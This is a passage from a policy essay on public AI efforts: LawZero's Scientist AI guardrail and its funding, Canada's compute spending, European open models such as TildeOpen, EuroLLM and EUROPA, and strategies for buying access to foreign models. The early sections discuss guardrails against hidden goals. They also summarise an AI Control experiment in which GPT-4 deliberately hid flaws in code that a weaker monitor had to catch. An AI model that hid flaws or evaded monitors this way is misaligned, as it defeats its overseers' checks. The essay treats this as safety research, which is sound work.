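If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The authors expect R to be tiny because a serious plot would need many wrong safety estimates that fit together, which random mistakes would rarely produce. They expect C to be modest because nothing in the training rewards such a plot.

The inequality itself is straightforward, but nobody has measured C or R, and people who disagree about whether goals can emerge in a predictor mostly disagree about C. Those who worry about hidden goals think that goal-seeking might help a network solve difficult problems, including prediction problems, so training could favour networks that do it, rather than picking networks at random, without anyone intending this. Bengio and his co-authors give reasons to doubt this, but they have to assume that the effect is limited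 to prove their theorem.

The argument also leaves out many practical dangers, including unintentional errors, deliberate misuse, questions written to trick the system, agents built on top of the predictor, and interactions between several predictors. A guardrail that let a weapon recipe through because it failed to recognise the chemistry would fall outside the guarantee, though for a buyer it could be just as bad as a guardrail with a hidden goal.

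### How capable a guardrail has to be

A guardrail much less capable than an agent could approve a dangerous plan because it couldn't understand it, so the 2025 paper requires the guardrail to be "at least as cognitively capable" as the AI it checks. If LawZero wants to guard the best agents, it therefore needs a model about as capable as those at the frontier, even if it never wants to sell one.

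*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anyone would use an untrusted AI if a trusted one of similar ability and cost were available. One answer is that the predictor would be an inconvenient replacement, because it returns probabilities and customers want a working program or a finished report. But Bengio and his co-authors suggest that the strongest guarantees might come from turning a Scientist AI into an agent and surrounding it with guardrails. If LawZero did this, it would be developing a competitor to the companies' agents and would face most of the costs of doing so.

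The requirement may be stricter than it needs to be, because checking work is often easier than doing it. In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2024) tested whether the weaker GPT-3.5 could help catch flaws that GPT-4 had deliberately hidden in computer programs. With a limited budget for expert review, their best methods did substantially better than simple safeguards. But the programs were short, and an agent far more capable than its monitor could probably hide flaws more effectively. A somewhat weaker guardrail looks useful mainly for tasks where people can recognise the harm once it is pointed out.

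LawZero's cheaper, short-term plan is to train an existing frontier model further to explain and estimate risks. Someone else would already have paid for most of the pretraining. LawZero would need a company's cooperation to use one of the best models, or would have to start from an open-weight model some months behind.

This shortcut gives up much of Scientist AI's appeal. An existing model has already learned to imitate people, and its developers have usually added reinforcement learning. If imitation and reinforcement learning produce hidden goals, a guardrail built from such a model may have those goals too. The long-term plan is to train from scratch to avoid this, so the version with the strongest safety argument also needs the most compute.

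### Experiments so far

The case for Scientist AI is mostly theoretical. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), written before LawZero existed, tested simple guardrails in a simulated gambling game. An agent chose between machines with different payouts, and payouts above a certain limit caused an explosion. The guardrails had to estimate the danger without knowing the machines' true settings, and the researchers compared how many explosions the guardrails prevented with how much reward the agent lost. The game was small enough for a computer to do most of the probability calculations that would be impossible in the real world, so the experiment illustrates the idea but doesn't show that it scales.

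One part of the design has better evidence behind it. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, trained a language model to sample many possible chains of reasoning in proportion to how well they explained the answer, much as the Explainer is supposed to do. They used generative flow networks, a method from Bengio's research group. With only 50 worked examples of arithmetic, this method did far better than standard training or an ordinary form of reinforcement learning, and it coped better with problems unlike those in training. The model had about 6 billion parameters, and the tasks were easy by the standards of 2026.

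According to the 2025 paper, researchers had not yet tried these probabilistic methods at the scale of frontier models. Nobody knows whether Scientist AI's error would fall with compute as fast as a language model's does, and EFAI faces the same uncertainty with its new architectures. LawZero also gives up some of the methods that have recently worked best. Companies have relied heavily on reinforcement learning to improve their agents, but LawZero's rules exclude rewarding a model for what it achieves in the world. It could still train on computer-checked proofs and programs, since those count as facts.

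Bengio and his co-authors expect more compute to make Scientist AI both more accurate and safer, because its training objective has a single correct solution and extra compute brings the network closer to it. If that holds at scale, LawZero could use more compute without weakening its safety argument, which would be an unusual advantage. But the correct solution depends on the data and the prior, so even with unlimited compute, the system would underestimate a danger that its data contained no evidence of.

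### What LawZero can afford

LawZero began with 15 employees and about US$30 million from donors. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025), Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months, which would have taken LawZero to the end of 2026. By late August 2025 it had raised more than US$35 million, including a grant from the Gates Foundation (The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*). It has since grown to about 30 people and plans to employ more than 200.

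No donor offered money on the scale this would need, but the federal government did, signing a letter of intent to support LawZero in February 2026. A source quoted in *Ottawa plans major investment in LawZero to support AI safety* put the amount under discussion at more than C$100 million, although this figure comes from a second-hand summary. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* reported at the time that LawZero could not yet say how much it was asking for.

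That month Canada and Germany also signed a declaration on AI cooperation, which the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) presents as a way to develop secure and sovereign technology among trusted partners. Their joint funding for LawZero followed on 16 September. Riehl says the laboratory has secured C$300 million, but LawZero (2026) describes a commitment of "up to" that amount. The governments have therefore moved from a letter of intent to a public commitment, but LawZero could receive less than C$300 million, since some of the money may depend on conditions or later decisions.

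The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and a large computing system. Only part of that system will be in Canada (Fortin, 2026, *ALL IN 2026*), and two Canadian companies, Hypertec and 5C, will provide that part. LawZero announced in July that Nvidia had also donated computing resources.

Staff alone could use up much of the C$300 million grant. Employing 200 people at C$250,000 each a year would use all of it in six years. If LawZero instead managed to spend half the grant on compute, a little over US$100 million, it could rent about 50 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips at US$2 an hour. At typical efficiency, those hours would provide about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is around a seventh of Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4, but about twelve times its estimate for Kimi K2.5.

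LawZero could therefore train a capable model if Scientist AI proved as efficient as an ordinary language model, which would be surprisingly good for a new method. According to the 2025 paper, full optimisation may take very large amounts of compute. The design also reduces the need for real data partly by generating huge quantities of artificial examples, which the network then has to process. LawZero would also need to use most of its computing hours for smaller experiments before attempting a large run.

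Using the guardrail would add a further cost. If it were as large as the agent and examined every action, it could roughly double the customer's computing bill, or more than double it if it wrote out several explanations each time. A bank or a power company might pay that for its riskiest decisions. For everyday office work, customers would probably prefer a smaller guardrail that checked only unusual actions.

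Even a successful Scientist AI might rank low on general tests, since LawZero isn't designing it to complete tasks. LawZero has a better chance of leading other laboratories in evidence of safety. It would need to show that its guardrail caught more dangerous actions than an ordinary model of similar cost, with no more false alarms. A laboratory with C$300 million could afford that experiment, and a good result would interest companies that already have frontier models.

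### Canada's public programme

Canada has long been better at producing AI researchers than at providing them with large computers. In 2017 it became the first country to fund a national AI strategy, with C$125 million for research and training. The money supported three institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. In 2022 the government announced a further phase worth more than C$443 million, including research posts, computing for academics and up to C$60 million to help the institutes turn research into products.

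The institutes employ or train many of the people a frontier laboratory would need. LawZero began inside Mila, which is still its operating partner. But researchers at the institutes mostly choose their own projects and publish the results, as they would at a university. None of the institutes has the budget or mandate to assign hundreds of people to one large model.

In December 2024, the government launched the C$2 billion Sovereign AI Compute Strategy in response to the shortage of computers. The strategy reserved up to C$700 million to encourage private data centres, up to C$1 billion for public computing and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies and researchers buy computing time.

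The first grant went to Cohere, a Toronto company that develops language models for businesses. The government offered it up to C$240 million in December 2024 and finalised the investment in March 2025, as part of a C$725 million project to obtain computing power in Canada. According to the Government of Canada's *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere* (2024), other Canadian firms would also be able to use the new data centre. Decoder.ca's *Canada Invests $240M in Cohere's AI Data Centre Initiative* (2024) reported that CoreWeave, an American company, would build it. The grant gives Canada more computing power at home but leaves it more dependent on American suppliers than the strategy's title suggests.

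The largest public project is a new supercomputer for researchers and companies. The strategy set aside up to C$705 million for it, and the federal budget of November 2025 raised planned spending on large public AI infrastructure to C$925.6 million over five years. The government had already set aside most of that money. On 15 April 2026 it opened the AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program, through which it will choose who builds and runs the supercomputer.

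C$925.6 million would buy roughly 13,000 H100-class chips at about US$50,000 each, including each chip's share of the servers, network and building, if none of the money went on running costs. This machine would be very good for Canadian science, and could also train a useful language model if the operator gave one team most of the chips for several months while others waited. Frontier developers have far more chips and don't have to share them. Another part of the strategy provides up to C$200 million to expand existing public systems, which would help with smaller experiments.

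Canada also pays for safety research outside LawZero. Its AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024, has a budget of C$50 million over five years. In July 2025 Canada joined a British project, with Bengio among its advisers, that offers researchers grants and computing time to study how to keep advanced AI under human control (Government of Canada, 2025). These programmes could test or improve a guardrail, but their budgets are too small to train a frontier model.

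In October 2025 Solomon opened a 30-day consultation on a new national AI strategy, which he planned to publish in early 2026. The government asked for ideas on research and talent, adoption by businesses, commercialisation, support for leading Canadian companies, safety and public trust, education, infrastructure and security, but did not include a publicly owned frontier model among the themes.

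The spending fits that list. Ottawa has bought computers for people who may want to train models, and it has backed a company and a nonprofit laboratory that have their own plans. It has not given any public body the job of building a frontier model or enough money to try. Cohere might try to build one if its customers and investors would pay for it. LawZero has no plans to sell a frontier model, but if its guardrail has to be as capable as the agents it checks, it will eventually need a model that capable. Those agents will keep improving while LawZero works on the design.

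## The case for open models built for public use

A model that doesn't top any rankings could still be useful to a Latvian ministry if it writes good Latvian and runs on the ministry's own machines. Many supporters of public AI would therefore spend the money on open, well-documented models in Europe's languages, and accept that Claude or GPT will stay more capable.

The Open Source Initiative's *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (2025), an open letter to Emmanuel Macron, Friedrich Merz and Ursula von der Leyen, argues that "Europe cannot buy sovereignty off a shelf, it has to build it". According to Open Future's *Open letter calls for EU to use open source AI*, the signatories want money to develop and maintain open AI, easier access to computers and data, and help for prospective users. Caudron argues in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* that Europe should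 stop competing to build the most powerful model and aim for the most useful ones.

### Reasons not to rely on existing models

English dominates the text developers train their models on, and its share grows as they collect more from the web. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) estimates that nearly 170 million Europeans have a first language that existing models cover only partly or badly. It cites a study in which Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, made a language error in about one of every six words it wrote.

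Language models also cost more to run in small languages. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a model processes it, and a tokenizer built mostly from English text cuts Latvian or Estonian words into many small pieces. If a page of Latvian takes twice as many tokens as the same page in English, a ministry needs about twice the computing power to process it, and the model can only take in a document half as long.

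Bergmanis and colleagues add that the problem is worst in models other than the commercial ones that large foreign companies host. Latvians may therefore already have access to an AI that speaks Latvian well, but foreign companies run it and set the terms of use.

Advocates also want models that outsiders can inspect. TildeOpen, the Latvian model that Bergmanis and colleagues built, shows why this matters. To keep out Russian state propaganda, the developers sorted their Russian text into 200 topics and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. A Russian-speaking teacher in Riga might think that the filter threw out a lot of perfectly good history, and can say so, because the developers published what they did. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can have that argument about Claude or GPT. (Knowing what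 went into a model still doesn't explain why it gave a particular answer.)

The fallback argument became much more concrete on 12 June 2026, when Washington cut off European access to Anthropic's latest models, as Caudron recounts. The EU got access to the company's most powerful model three months late, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Renting an American company's servers inside Europe may not help. Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* quotes the Commission's concern that such services could still be subject to foreign law and could be degraded or disrupted.

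Nobody can switch off a model that runs on a hospital's own computers, whether it comes from a European public programme or a Chinese company. Anyone who has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro can keep using it whatever Moonshot or the Chinese government decides, and it is far more capable than anything a European public programme has released. Italy and Czechia already restrict remote use of models from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, but allow people to run them locally. Relying on downloaded Chinese models isn't a complete solution, because Moonshot might stop publishing its weights and its models may have political biases that are hard to find. Still, a government that mainly feared losing access could store several good open-weight models and spend its money on servers.

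A programme focused mainly on language could also take an existing model and train it further on local text, which costs much less than training one from scratch. The Commission's translators have tried this. EuroHPC JU's *Leveraging high quality internal data of the European Institutions at scale* describes their plan to continue training an existing model on the EU's large store of official translations, using 50,000 node-hours (200,000 GPU-hours, at four GPUs per node) on the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy. Bielik, one of the better-known Polish models, began as an enlarged version of a Mistral model.

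Training from scratch is necessary only for those who want to inspect everything that went into a model, because further training of a Moonshot or Mistral model will not reveal what its developer originally trained it on. Projects that train from scratch spend a lot to make full inspection possible, and should be able to name someone who needs it.

### BLOOM, EuroLLM and TildeOpen

BLOOM, released in July 2022, was one of the earliest of these projects and the largest relative to the frontier of its time. It had 176 billion parameters, one billion more than GPT-3. More than a thousand researchers worked on it through BigScience, a temporary collaboration coordinated by the American company Hugging Face. They trained it on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, for about three and a half months, using roughly 1.1 million GPU-hours. French public bodies contributed computing time worth an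 estimated €3 million.

BLOOM covered 46 human languages, but only four were official EU languages: English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Its developers did not deliberately include German, Italian or Polish text. Liang and colleagues at Stanford (2022) compared 30 models in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. OpenAI's best model won more than 90% of its head-to-head comparisons on accuracy, while BLOOM won fewer than half. BigScience had matched GPT-3's size two years after GPT-3 came out, and by then OpenAI had improved GPT-3 with further training. BigScience was never meant to be permanent, and nobody trained a larger BLOOM.

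The EuroLLM project set out to cover the languages that BLOOM had left out. *EuroLLM-9B* (2025) describes a plan for open models in all 24 official EU languages and 11 others. The developers called the 9-billion-parameter version, released in December 2024, the most capable open European model of its size at the time.

Its successor has 22.6 billion parameters. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes training on about 4 trillion tokens in three stages, with the best text saved for the later ones. The University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM-22B* reports that the consortium trained it from scratch on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona. By the usual rule of thumb, the training took about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP. At typical efficiency, that is roughly 400,000 Nvidia H100 chip-hours, which would cost less than US$1 million to rent. Salaries, failed runs and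 experiments would add to that cost.

EuroLLM still depends on foreign models, though less obviously. For the later training, its developers collected questions from public datasets, used models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta to generate answers, and kept the best ones. They published the resulting data, so anyone can check this. But like any distillation, the method depends on somebody else releasing stronger models.

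EuroLLM-22B's developers say it is competitive with models of similar size. They compared it with open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, running every model in non-reasoning mode. This seems fair to EuroLLM, which is not a reasoning model, but someone choosing a model for a difficult task would leave reasoning on.

#### What TildeOpen is good at

Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, tried to treat small languages more equally, although there isn't much text in them. After cleaning, it had 397 billion tokens of English but fewer than 10 billion of Latvian and about half a billion of Maltese. It repeated the text in the smaller languages up to two and a half times. It also changed the mixture during training, using equal amounts of each language for the first 7.5% and last 25% of the 2 trillion training tokens, and proportions closer to the natural ones in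 between.

TildeOpen has 30 billion parameters. Bergmanis and colleagues put its training at about 1.5 million GPU-hours on AMD chips in the Finnish supercomputer LUMI. The press often reports 2 million, a figure that probably comes from the prize that paid for the training. The European Cluster Collaboration Platform's *AI-BOOST Large AI Grand Challenge* lists up to €250,000 and 2 million GPU-hours for each winner of an earlier EU contest. At US$2 an hour, the price of the newer H100 chip, Tilde's 1.5 million hours would have cost US$3 million.

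Bergmanis and colleagues compared TildeOpen with Google's Gemma 2, an early version of EuroLLM-22B, and ALIA, a Spanish public model with 40 billion parameters. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | TildeOpen | EuroLLM-22B (preview) | ALIA-40B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence (MultiBLiMP) | 99.0 | 96.4 | 96.7 | 95.7 |
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 84.7 | 82.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
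| Science questions (ARC, translated) | 65.3 | 65.6 | 65.9 | 72.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU, translated) | 59.9 | 59.3 | 60.7 | 69.3 |
| National school exams | 66.6 | 62.5 | 62.7 | 71.2 |

TildeOpen made less than a quarter as many grammar mistakes as Gemma 2. When people checked the models' writing in some of the smaller languages, they found more than ten times as many mistakes in Gemma 2's text as in TildeOpen's.

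But Gemma 2 scored 5 to 9 points higher on the last three tests, which measure knowledge, and all three European models did about equally badly on them. This makes sense, since ten billion tokens of Latvian can teach a model to write the language but contain only a small part of what people know. Gemma 2 is also an older model, from June 2024. Alibaba has reported about 87% for the base version of its largest Qwen3 model, from April 2025, on a different translation of the same general-knowledge test. That translation covers a different set of languages, with more major ones, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but a 27-point gap is large. That Qwen3 model also took about thirteen times as much compute to train as TildeOpen.

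A ministry might reasonably want TildeOpen to draft its letters and something else to answer its questions.

### Tools and voices: OpenEuroLLM and Kyutai

OpenEuroLLM began in February 2025 and has a budget of €37.4 million over three years, more than half of it from the EU. It gets its supercomputer time separately. Its corporate partners include Aleph Alpha in Germany and AMD's Finnish AI laboratory. The project promises to publish its data, code, documentation and tests as well as its models.

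Much of what it has released is for people who build models. Its public code covers data catalogues, pretraining, later training and automatic testing. In 2025, it and a related project, HPLT, released 38 small reference models, each with about 2 billion parameters and mostly trained on a single language. A researcher can use these to check whether a new Slovak dataset is better than the old one before paying for a large training run. Companies rarely share such useful work, although it wouldn't directly help a hospital that wants a chatbot.

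Kyutai, the nonprofit laboratory in Paris, chose to work on spoken conversation, a subject in which it could be early. Its founding donors, including the French telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, pledged close to €300 million in 2023. Its best-known system, Moshi, can listen while it talks. Most voice assistants at the time turned speech into text, had a language model write a reply and then read the reply aloud, which took several seconds and lost the speaker's tone. Moshi works on the sound directly and answers in about a fifth of a second, as Défossez and colleagues describe in *Moshi* (2024). The public could try it in July 2024, some weeks before OpenAI opened its new voice mode to a first small group.

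The text model inside Moshi has only 7 billion parameters, and Moshi's general knowledge was limited. Kyutai has also made Helium 1, a 2-billion-parameter model for the EU's official languages that is small enough to run on a phone. Neither is a frontier model in general, but with Moshi a small nonprofit briefly led in something people wanted. In late 2025 several of Kyutai's founding researchers left to start Gradium, a voice company with US$70 million from investors. This counts as a success if the purpose was to create European companies, but Kyutai still has to replace the researchers who left.

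### EUROPA

The EU's most ambitious open-model project tries to have both things, with a model that is open and multilingual and also belongs at the frontier. The Commission opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge on 13 February 2026 and gave applicants two months. The conditions appear in Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), published by the Italian computing centre that runs Leonardo:

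- A company had to lead the team, and the companies taking part had to be established in the EU and under EU control. Universities could join.
- Applicants needed experience of developing models with more than 100 billion parameters, as well as expertise in all the official EU languages.
- The model had to have at least 400 billion parameters and a modular design, comply with the EU's AI Act, and come with open weights and an open architecture.
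- A single winner would get up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year, plus support from the AI Factories.

The experience requirement ruled out Tilde and nearly every university in Europe. The prize Cineca describes also includes no money, so the winner has to find its own funding for staff and data.

The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) announced on 19 June that the team led by Domyn had won. Domyn, a Milan company that Uljan Sharka founded in 2016 as iGenius, sells AI to banks, governments and heavy industry. Its partners are two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, IAIS and IIS. Fraunhofer IAIS also belongs to OpenEuroLLM, so the new project can at least draw on OpenEuroLLM's experience.

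Domyn has made large models before. heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* lists Domyn-Large, with 263 billion parameters, and Colosseum-355B. But the company made Colosseum-355B by enlarging an existing model and training it further, which took two months on more than 3,000 H100 chips, according to NVIDIA's *Continued Pretraining of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Sovereign AI and Regulated Industries*. EUROPA's model will be trained from scratch. Domyn has compared its larger system with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but this is weak evidence that the company can reach the frontier of 2027, because both of those models date from 2024 and nobody else has reproduced the comparison.

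Marchandon's Reuters report of 25 June, *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*, describes Sharka's plans for a fully open and reproducible model that companies and governments could run free of charge. Domyn expected its first data agreements with governments within weeks. Some of the money behind Europe's sovereign model comes from Abu Dhabi's G42, one of Domyn's backers. This doesn't break the rule on EU control if G42 has only a minority stake.

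News of the model has been sparse since then. *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign press reports from 30 October, gives a planned size of about 500 billion parameters and a release in 2027. Ten days earlier, Domyn had released Domyn Edge, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 13 trillion tokens using Leonardo. It had already used the same machine for a 10-billion-parameter model in May (Domyn, 2026). Small models are a sensible way to test data and software before a large run, but they don't resolve most of the large run's difficulties.

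Sharka maintains that Europe already has the computers it needs. Domyn's *Europe Is Defining Its Place in the AI Race* (2026) argues that people confuse the compute needed to build a frontier model with the larger amount needed to serve it to hundreds of millions of users. The distinction is fair, and users can run an open model on their own computers. But a laboratory with far too little compute to serve all of Europe may also have too little to train a frontier model. Whether 2.5% of EuroHPC is enough for training depends on which machines the consortium gets and how much text it trains on.

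#### The cluster of 6,000 chips

Some press reports give EUROPA a separate cluster of about 6,000 chips. That matches the size of Colosseum, a supercomputer that Domyn is building for itself in southern Italy and that shares its name with the model. Reuters' *Italian startup iGenius and Nvidia to build major AI system* described a plan for about 80 Nvidia machines with 72 chips each, or 5,760 chips, expected to be online by the middle of 2025. Domyn was still developing the supercomputer in June 2026, according to Trabucchi's *Frontier AI Grand Challenge*. *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August Domyn had raised about US$1.1 billion, some 90% of it debt, to expand the system.

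The Commission does not mention Colosseum, Domyn's supercomputer, in its announcement of the award. Domyn (2026) names only the EuroHPC share as part of the prize and mentions Colosseum separately, in a description of the company. The cluster exists, but it is not part of the public award, and neither announcement includes a promise by Domyn to use it for EUROPA. The cluster's lenders will presumably expect much of its capacity to go to paying customers.

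If Domyn used Colosseum for EUROPA, the project would have a much better chance. But the advertised 115 exaflops (115 billion billion operations a second) overstates how fast Colosseum could train a model, because the figure is for very low-precision arithmetic, which suits running a model better than training one. At the 16-bit precision developers have commonly used for training, the chips' theoretical maximum is about an eighth of that.

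### Why 400 billion parameters don't make a frontier model

The European Commission twice describes 400 billion parameters as a scale associated with the world's most advanced systems, or close to it. Its original call, *Turning strategy into action* (2026), requires a "computational capacity equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters". That phrase means little, because a model's total parameter count does not determine how much compute its training takes.

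The rule of thumb for training compute gives these totals for four of the models above:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 176 | 0.37 | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| TildeOpen | 30 | 2 | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| EuroLLM-22B | 22.6 | 4 | 5.4 × 10²³ |
| Domyn Edge | 4 | 13 | 3.1 × 10²³ |

BLOOM has 44 times as many parameters as Domyn Edge but took only a quarter more compute to train, because BigScience trained it on little text for its size, about two tokens per parameter. In March 2022, the month BLOOM's training began, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the same compute produces a better model when it is used to train a smaller one on more text. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher but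 more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test, scoring 68% on the general-knowledge test MMLU against Gopher's 60%. Their results suggested using about 20 tokens per parameter, and developers have since used far more, because a small model costs less to run.

The modular designs that the Commission asks for make the parameter count even less informative. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a router sends each token to only a few of many separate blocks, called experts. Two models could each have 500 billion parameters, but one might use 25 billion of them for each token and the other 100 billion. Training the second on the same text would take four times as much compute. A team could also meet a minimum parameter count by adding experts that improve the model only slightly.

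A European laboratory can build a model with well over 400 billion parameters and still be some way from the frontier. Mistral, which has more experience than Domyn of building models from scratch, has built Large 4 with a trillion parameters. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reports that Large 4 was the best model from outside the United States and China, but that it scored 38 on Artificial Analysis' index, behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

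Contestants tend to deliver what a funder measures. According to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, the contest that funded TildeOpen called for at least 30 billion parameters, and TildeOpen has 30 billion. If the Commission had set a minimum score on private tests, or a maximum lag behind the best open-weight model, EUROPA would have a meaningful performance target.

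Size also limits public use. At one byte per parameter, TildeOpen takes up 30 gigabytes and fits on a single H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A 500-billion-parameter model needs at least seven H100s just to hold its 500 gigabytes of weights, even if only a few experts are active at a time. A large ministry could run one, but a school would have to use somebody else's server. The EU could solve this by training smaller models on the large model's answers.

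### The54's complaint

The most common criticism of this approach is that it has produced many models but no good ones. Kostanic (2026) makes this criticism in the headline of *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive*, an interview with Piotr Sankowski, a Polish researcher on EFAI's advisory committee. Sankowski helped to start The54, a group of founders and scientists from across the EU. Its 59 members include Yann LeCun and the heads of the European AI companies ElevenLabs, DeepL and Lovable.

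The54's open letter *Europe Cannot Sleep Through the AI Revolution* (2026) covers much more than national models. It says that Europe is competing with a fraction of its rivals' capital and compute, and that money left out of the EU's 2028–2034 budget "will not exist before 2035". It calls for simpler rules, more investment in growing companies, a dedicated AI budget and well-funded research institutions like the existing ELLIS Institutes. Euronews' *Europe's AI leaders warn the window to compete is closing* (2026) covered the appeal in November. The letter also calls for EU technology budgets to go to European AI providers, which would directly benefit some of the signatories, though that doesn't disprove their argument about the models.

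The complaint that open models built for public use aren't competitive looks right if "competitive" means close to the best open-weight models on general tests. TildeOpen and EuroLLM, which are among the stronger of these models, trailed a mid-sized Google model from 2024 on general knowledge.

It is less clear that splitting the effort 35 ways is the cause. Suppose every national project had used as much compute as TildeOpen, though many probably used less. Together they would have used 35 × 3.6 × 10²³, or about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is roughly twice the estimate for Kimi K2.5, so a single team with all that compute could perhaps have trained a very good open model, and Europe would be better off with one. But it is less than a seventieth of the 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI now estimates for GPT-6 Astra, the highest figure in its database according to Our World in Data. Merging the projects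 would have ended the duplication but still left Europe far from the frontier.

Defenders of the national models reply that their builders had other aims. Tilde wanted a model that wrote correct Latvian and Lithuanian, and it built one. The Commission's translators wanted a model that could write in the EU's style. A university that trains a modest model from scratch also teaches people how to do it, and some of them may later work for EFAI or Mistral. The Intelligence Index is therefore a poor measure of whether these projects succeeded.

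I find this mostly persuasive for

 models that have a known user, such as the translators' one, and less so for those whose builders cannot name an office that uses them. Good grammar is worth paying for only if somebody chooses the model because of it, and commercial models keep improving in small languages too. A national model also needs an owner after the grant ends, to correct its faults and move it to a better base when one appears. Open Future makes the same point about public technology in general, that funding has to cover deployment and maintenance as well as research.

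This defence does not apply to EUROPA. The Commission has said that its model is to "perform at the forefront of global AI capabilities", so people will be entitled to compare it with the best models available when it is released.

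## The case for buying access or backing companies instead

A hospital that wants to use a frontier model needs it to be good, affordable and still available next year, but doesn't need it to have been trained in Europe. Governments could therefore pay for secure use of foreign models, or help European companies that already build their own, rather than fund public frontier laboratories.

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) makes the fullest argument for access. Monika Schnitzer, who chairs Germany's council of economic experts, convened the group that wrote it, and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank, edited it. Its senior council included the economist Philippe Aghion, the former EU competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager and LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio. Listed contributors do not necessarily endorse the whole text.

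The group uses "transformative" AI to mean systems that change the economy, science and geopolitics much faster than any earlier technology did. According to Nič (2026), in *Evropa a špičková AI*, the group assumes in its recommendations that such systems will arrive by the end of the decade, though it admits this is open to dispute. If they do, a country without the best models could fall behind in nearly everything at once. Someone who expects slower change can be much more relaxed about using a model that is six months old.

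### The objection to a European frontier project

Europe could guarantee its access to frontier models by building one or by securing the use of foreign ones. Schnitzer and her co-authors concentrate on foreign models "because of the extremely high costs of a successful European frontier AI project". Nič reports their estimate that a serious attempt would cost about €800 billion over the first three years. That is more per year than the EU's annual budget, and the total is about 25 times what CFG estimated for a CERN for AI.

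They also think that a half-hearted attempt would probably be the worst course. Their figures suggest that a laboratory that only came close to the frontier would earn very little towards its next model, because customers pay a hundred times as much for access to American frontier models as for a European "fast follower".

This is a strong objection to a project that has to win customers. It is weaker against a public model that serves as insurance, because a good alternative helps a buyer even if the buyer never uses it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a frontier model is worth €100 million a year to a government, and the best model it could run itself is worth €30 million. The government should then pay a foreign supplier at most €70 million a year. If the alternative improves until it is worth €60 million, that limit falls to €40 million. The alternative doesn't have to be European,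 though. An equally good open-weight model from China would lower the price just as much.

### Trading sites and electricity for access

The strategy's main proposal is a trade called "compute for access". A host country would offer an American or Chinese company a data centre site and a fast permit. In return, the company would sign a contract giving the host the same access to its models as the company's customers in its home country, including models that it releases only to selected users. These companies are short of places where they can build data centres and connect them to the grid quickly. Europe has cheap electricity in France, Scandinavia, Spain and Portugal, and old industrial sites in Germany and Poland that already have very large grid connections.

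The data centre would help enforce the contract because it would stand on European soil and cost tens of billions of euros. A company that broke its promise could lose its favourable electricity supply and, in an extreme case, its chips.

Economists know this situation from mines and oil wells, where the host country has to attract a foreign company but holds the stronger position once the company has invested. But AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, so the host would keep its advantage only if the company kept installing new ones, and a company that was thinking of breaking the contract could stop. The contract would also have to cover models that don't exist yet, because guaranteed access to a 2026 model will be worth little in 2029.

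Schnitzer and her co-authors make more than 40 recommendations. They want states to bring frontier AI expertise into public institutions, protect critical infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks, and make Europe the world leader in technology for testing AI and keeping it safe. They also want Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity to rise from about 5% to 15% by 2030. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year...*, points out that the global total will also keep growing. If it grew fourfold, Europe's capacity would have to grow twelvefold to reach that share.

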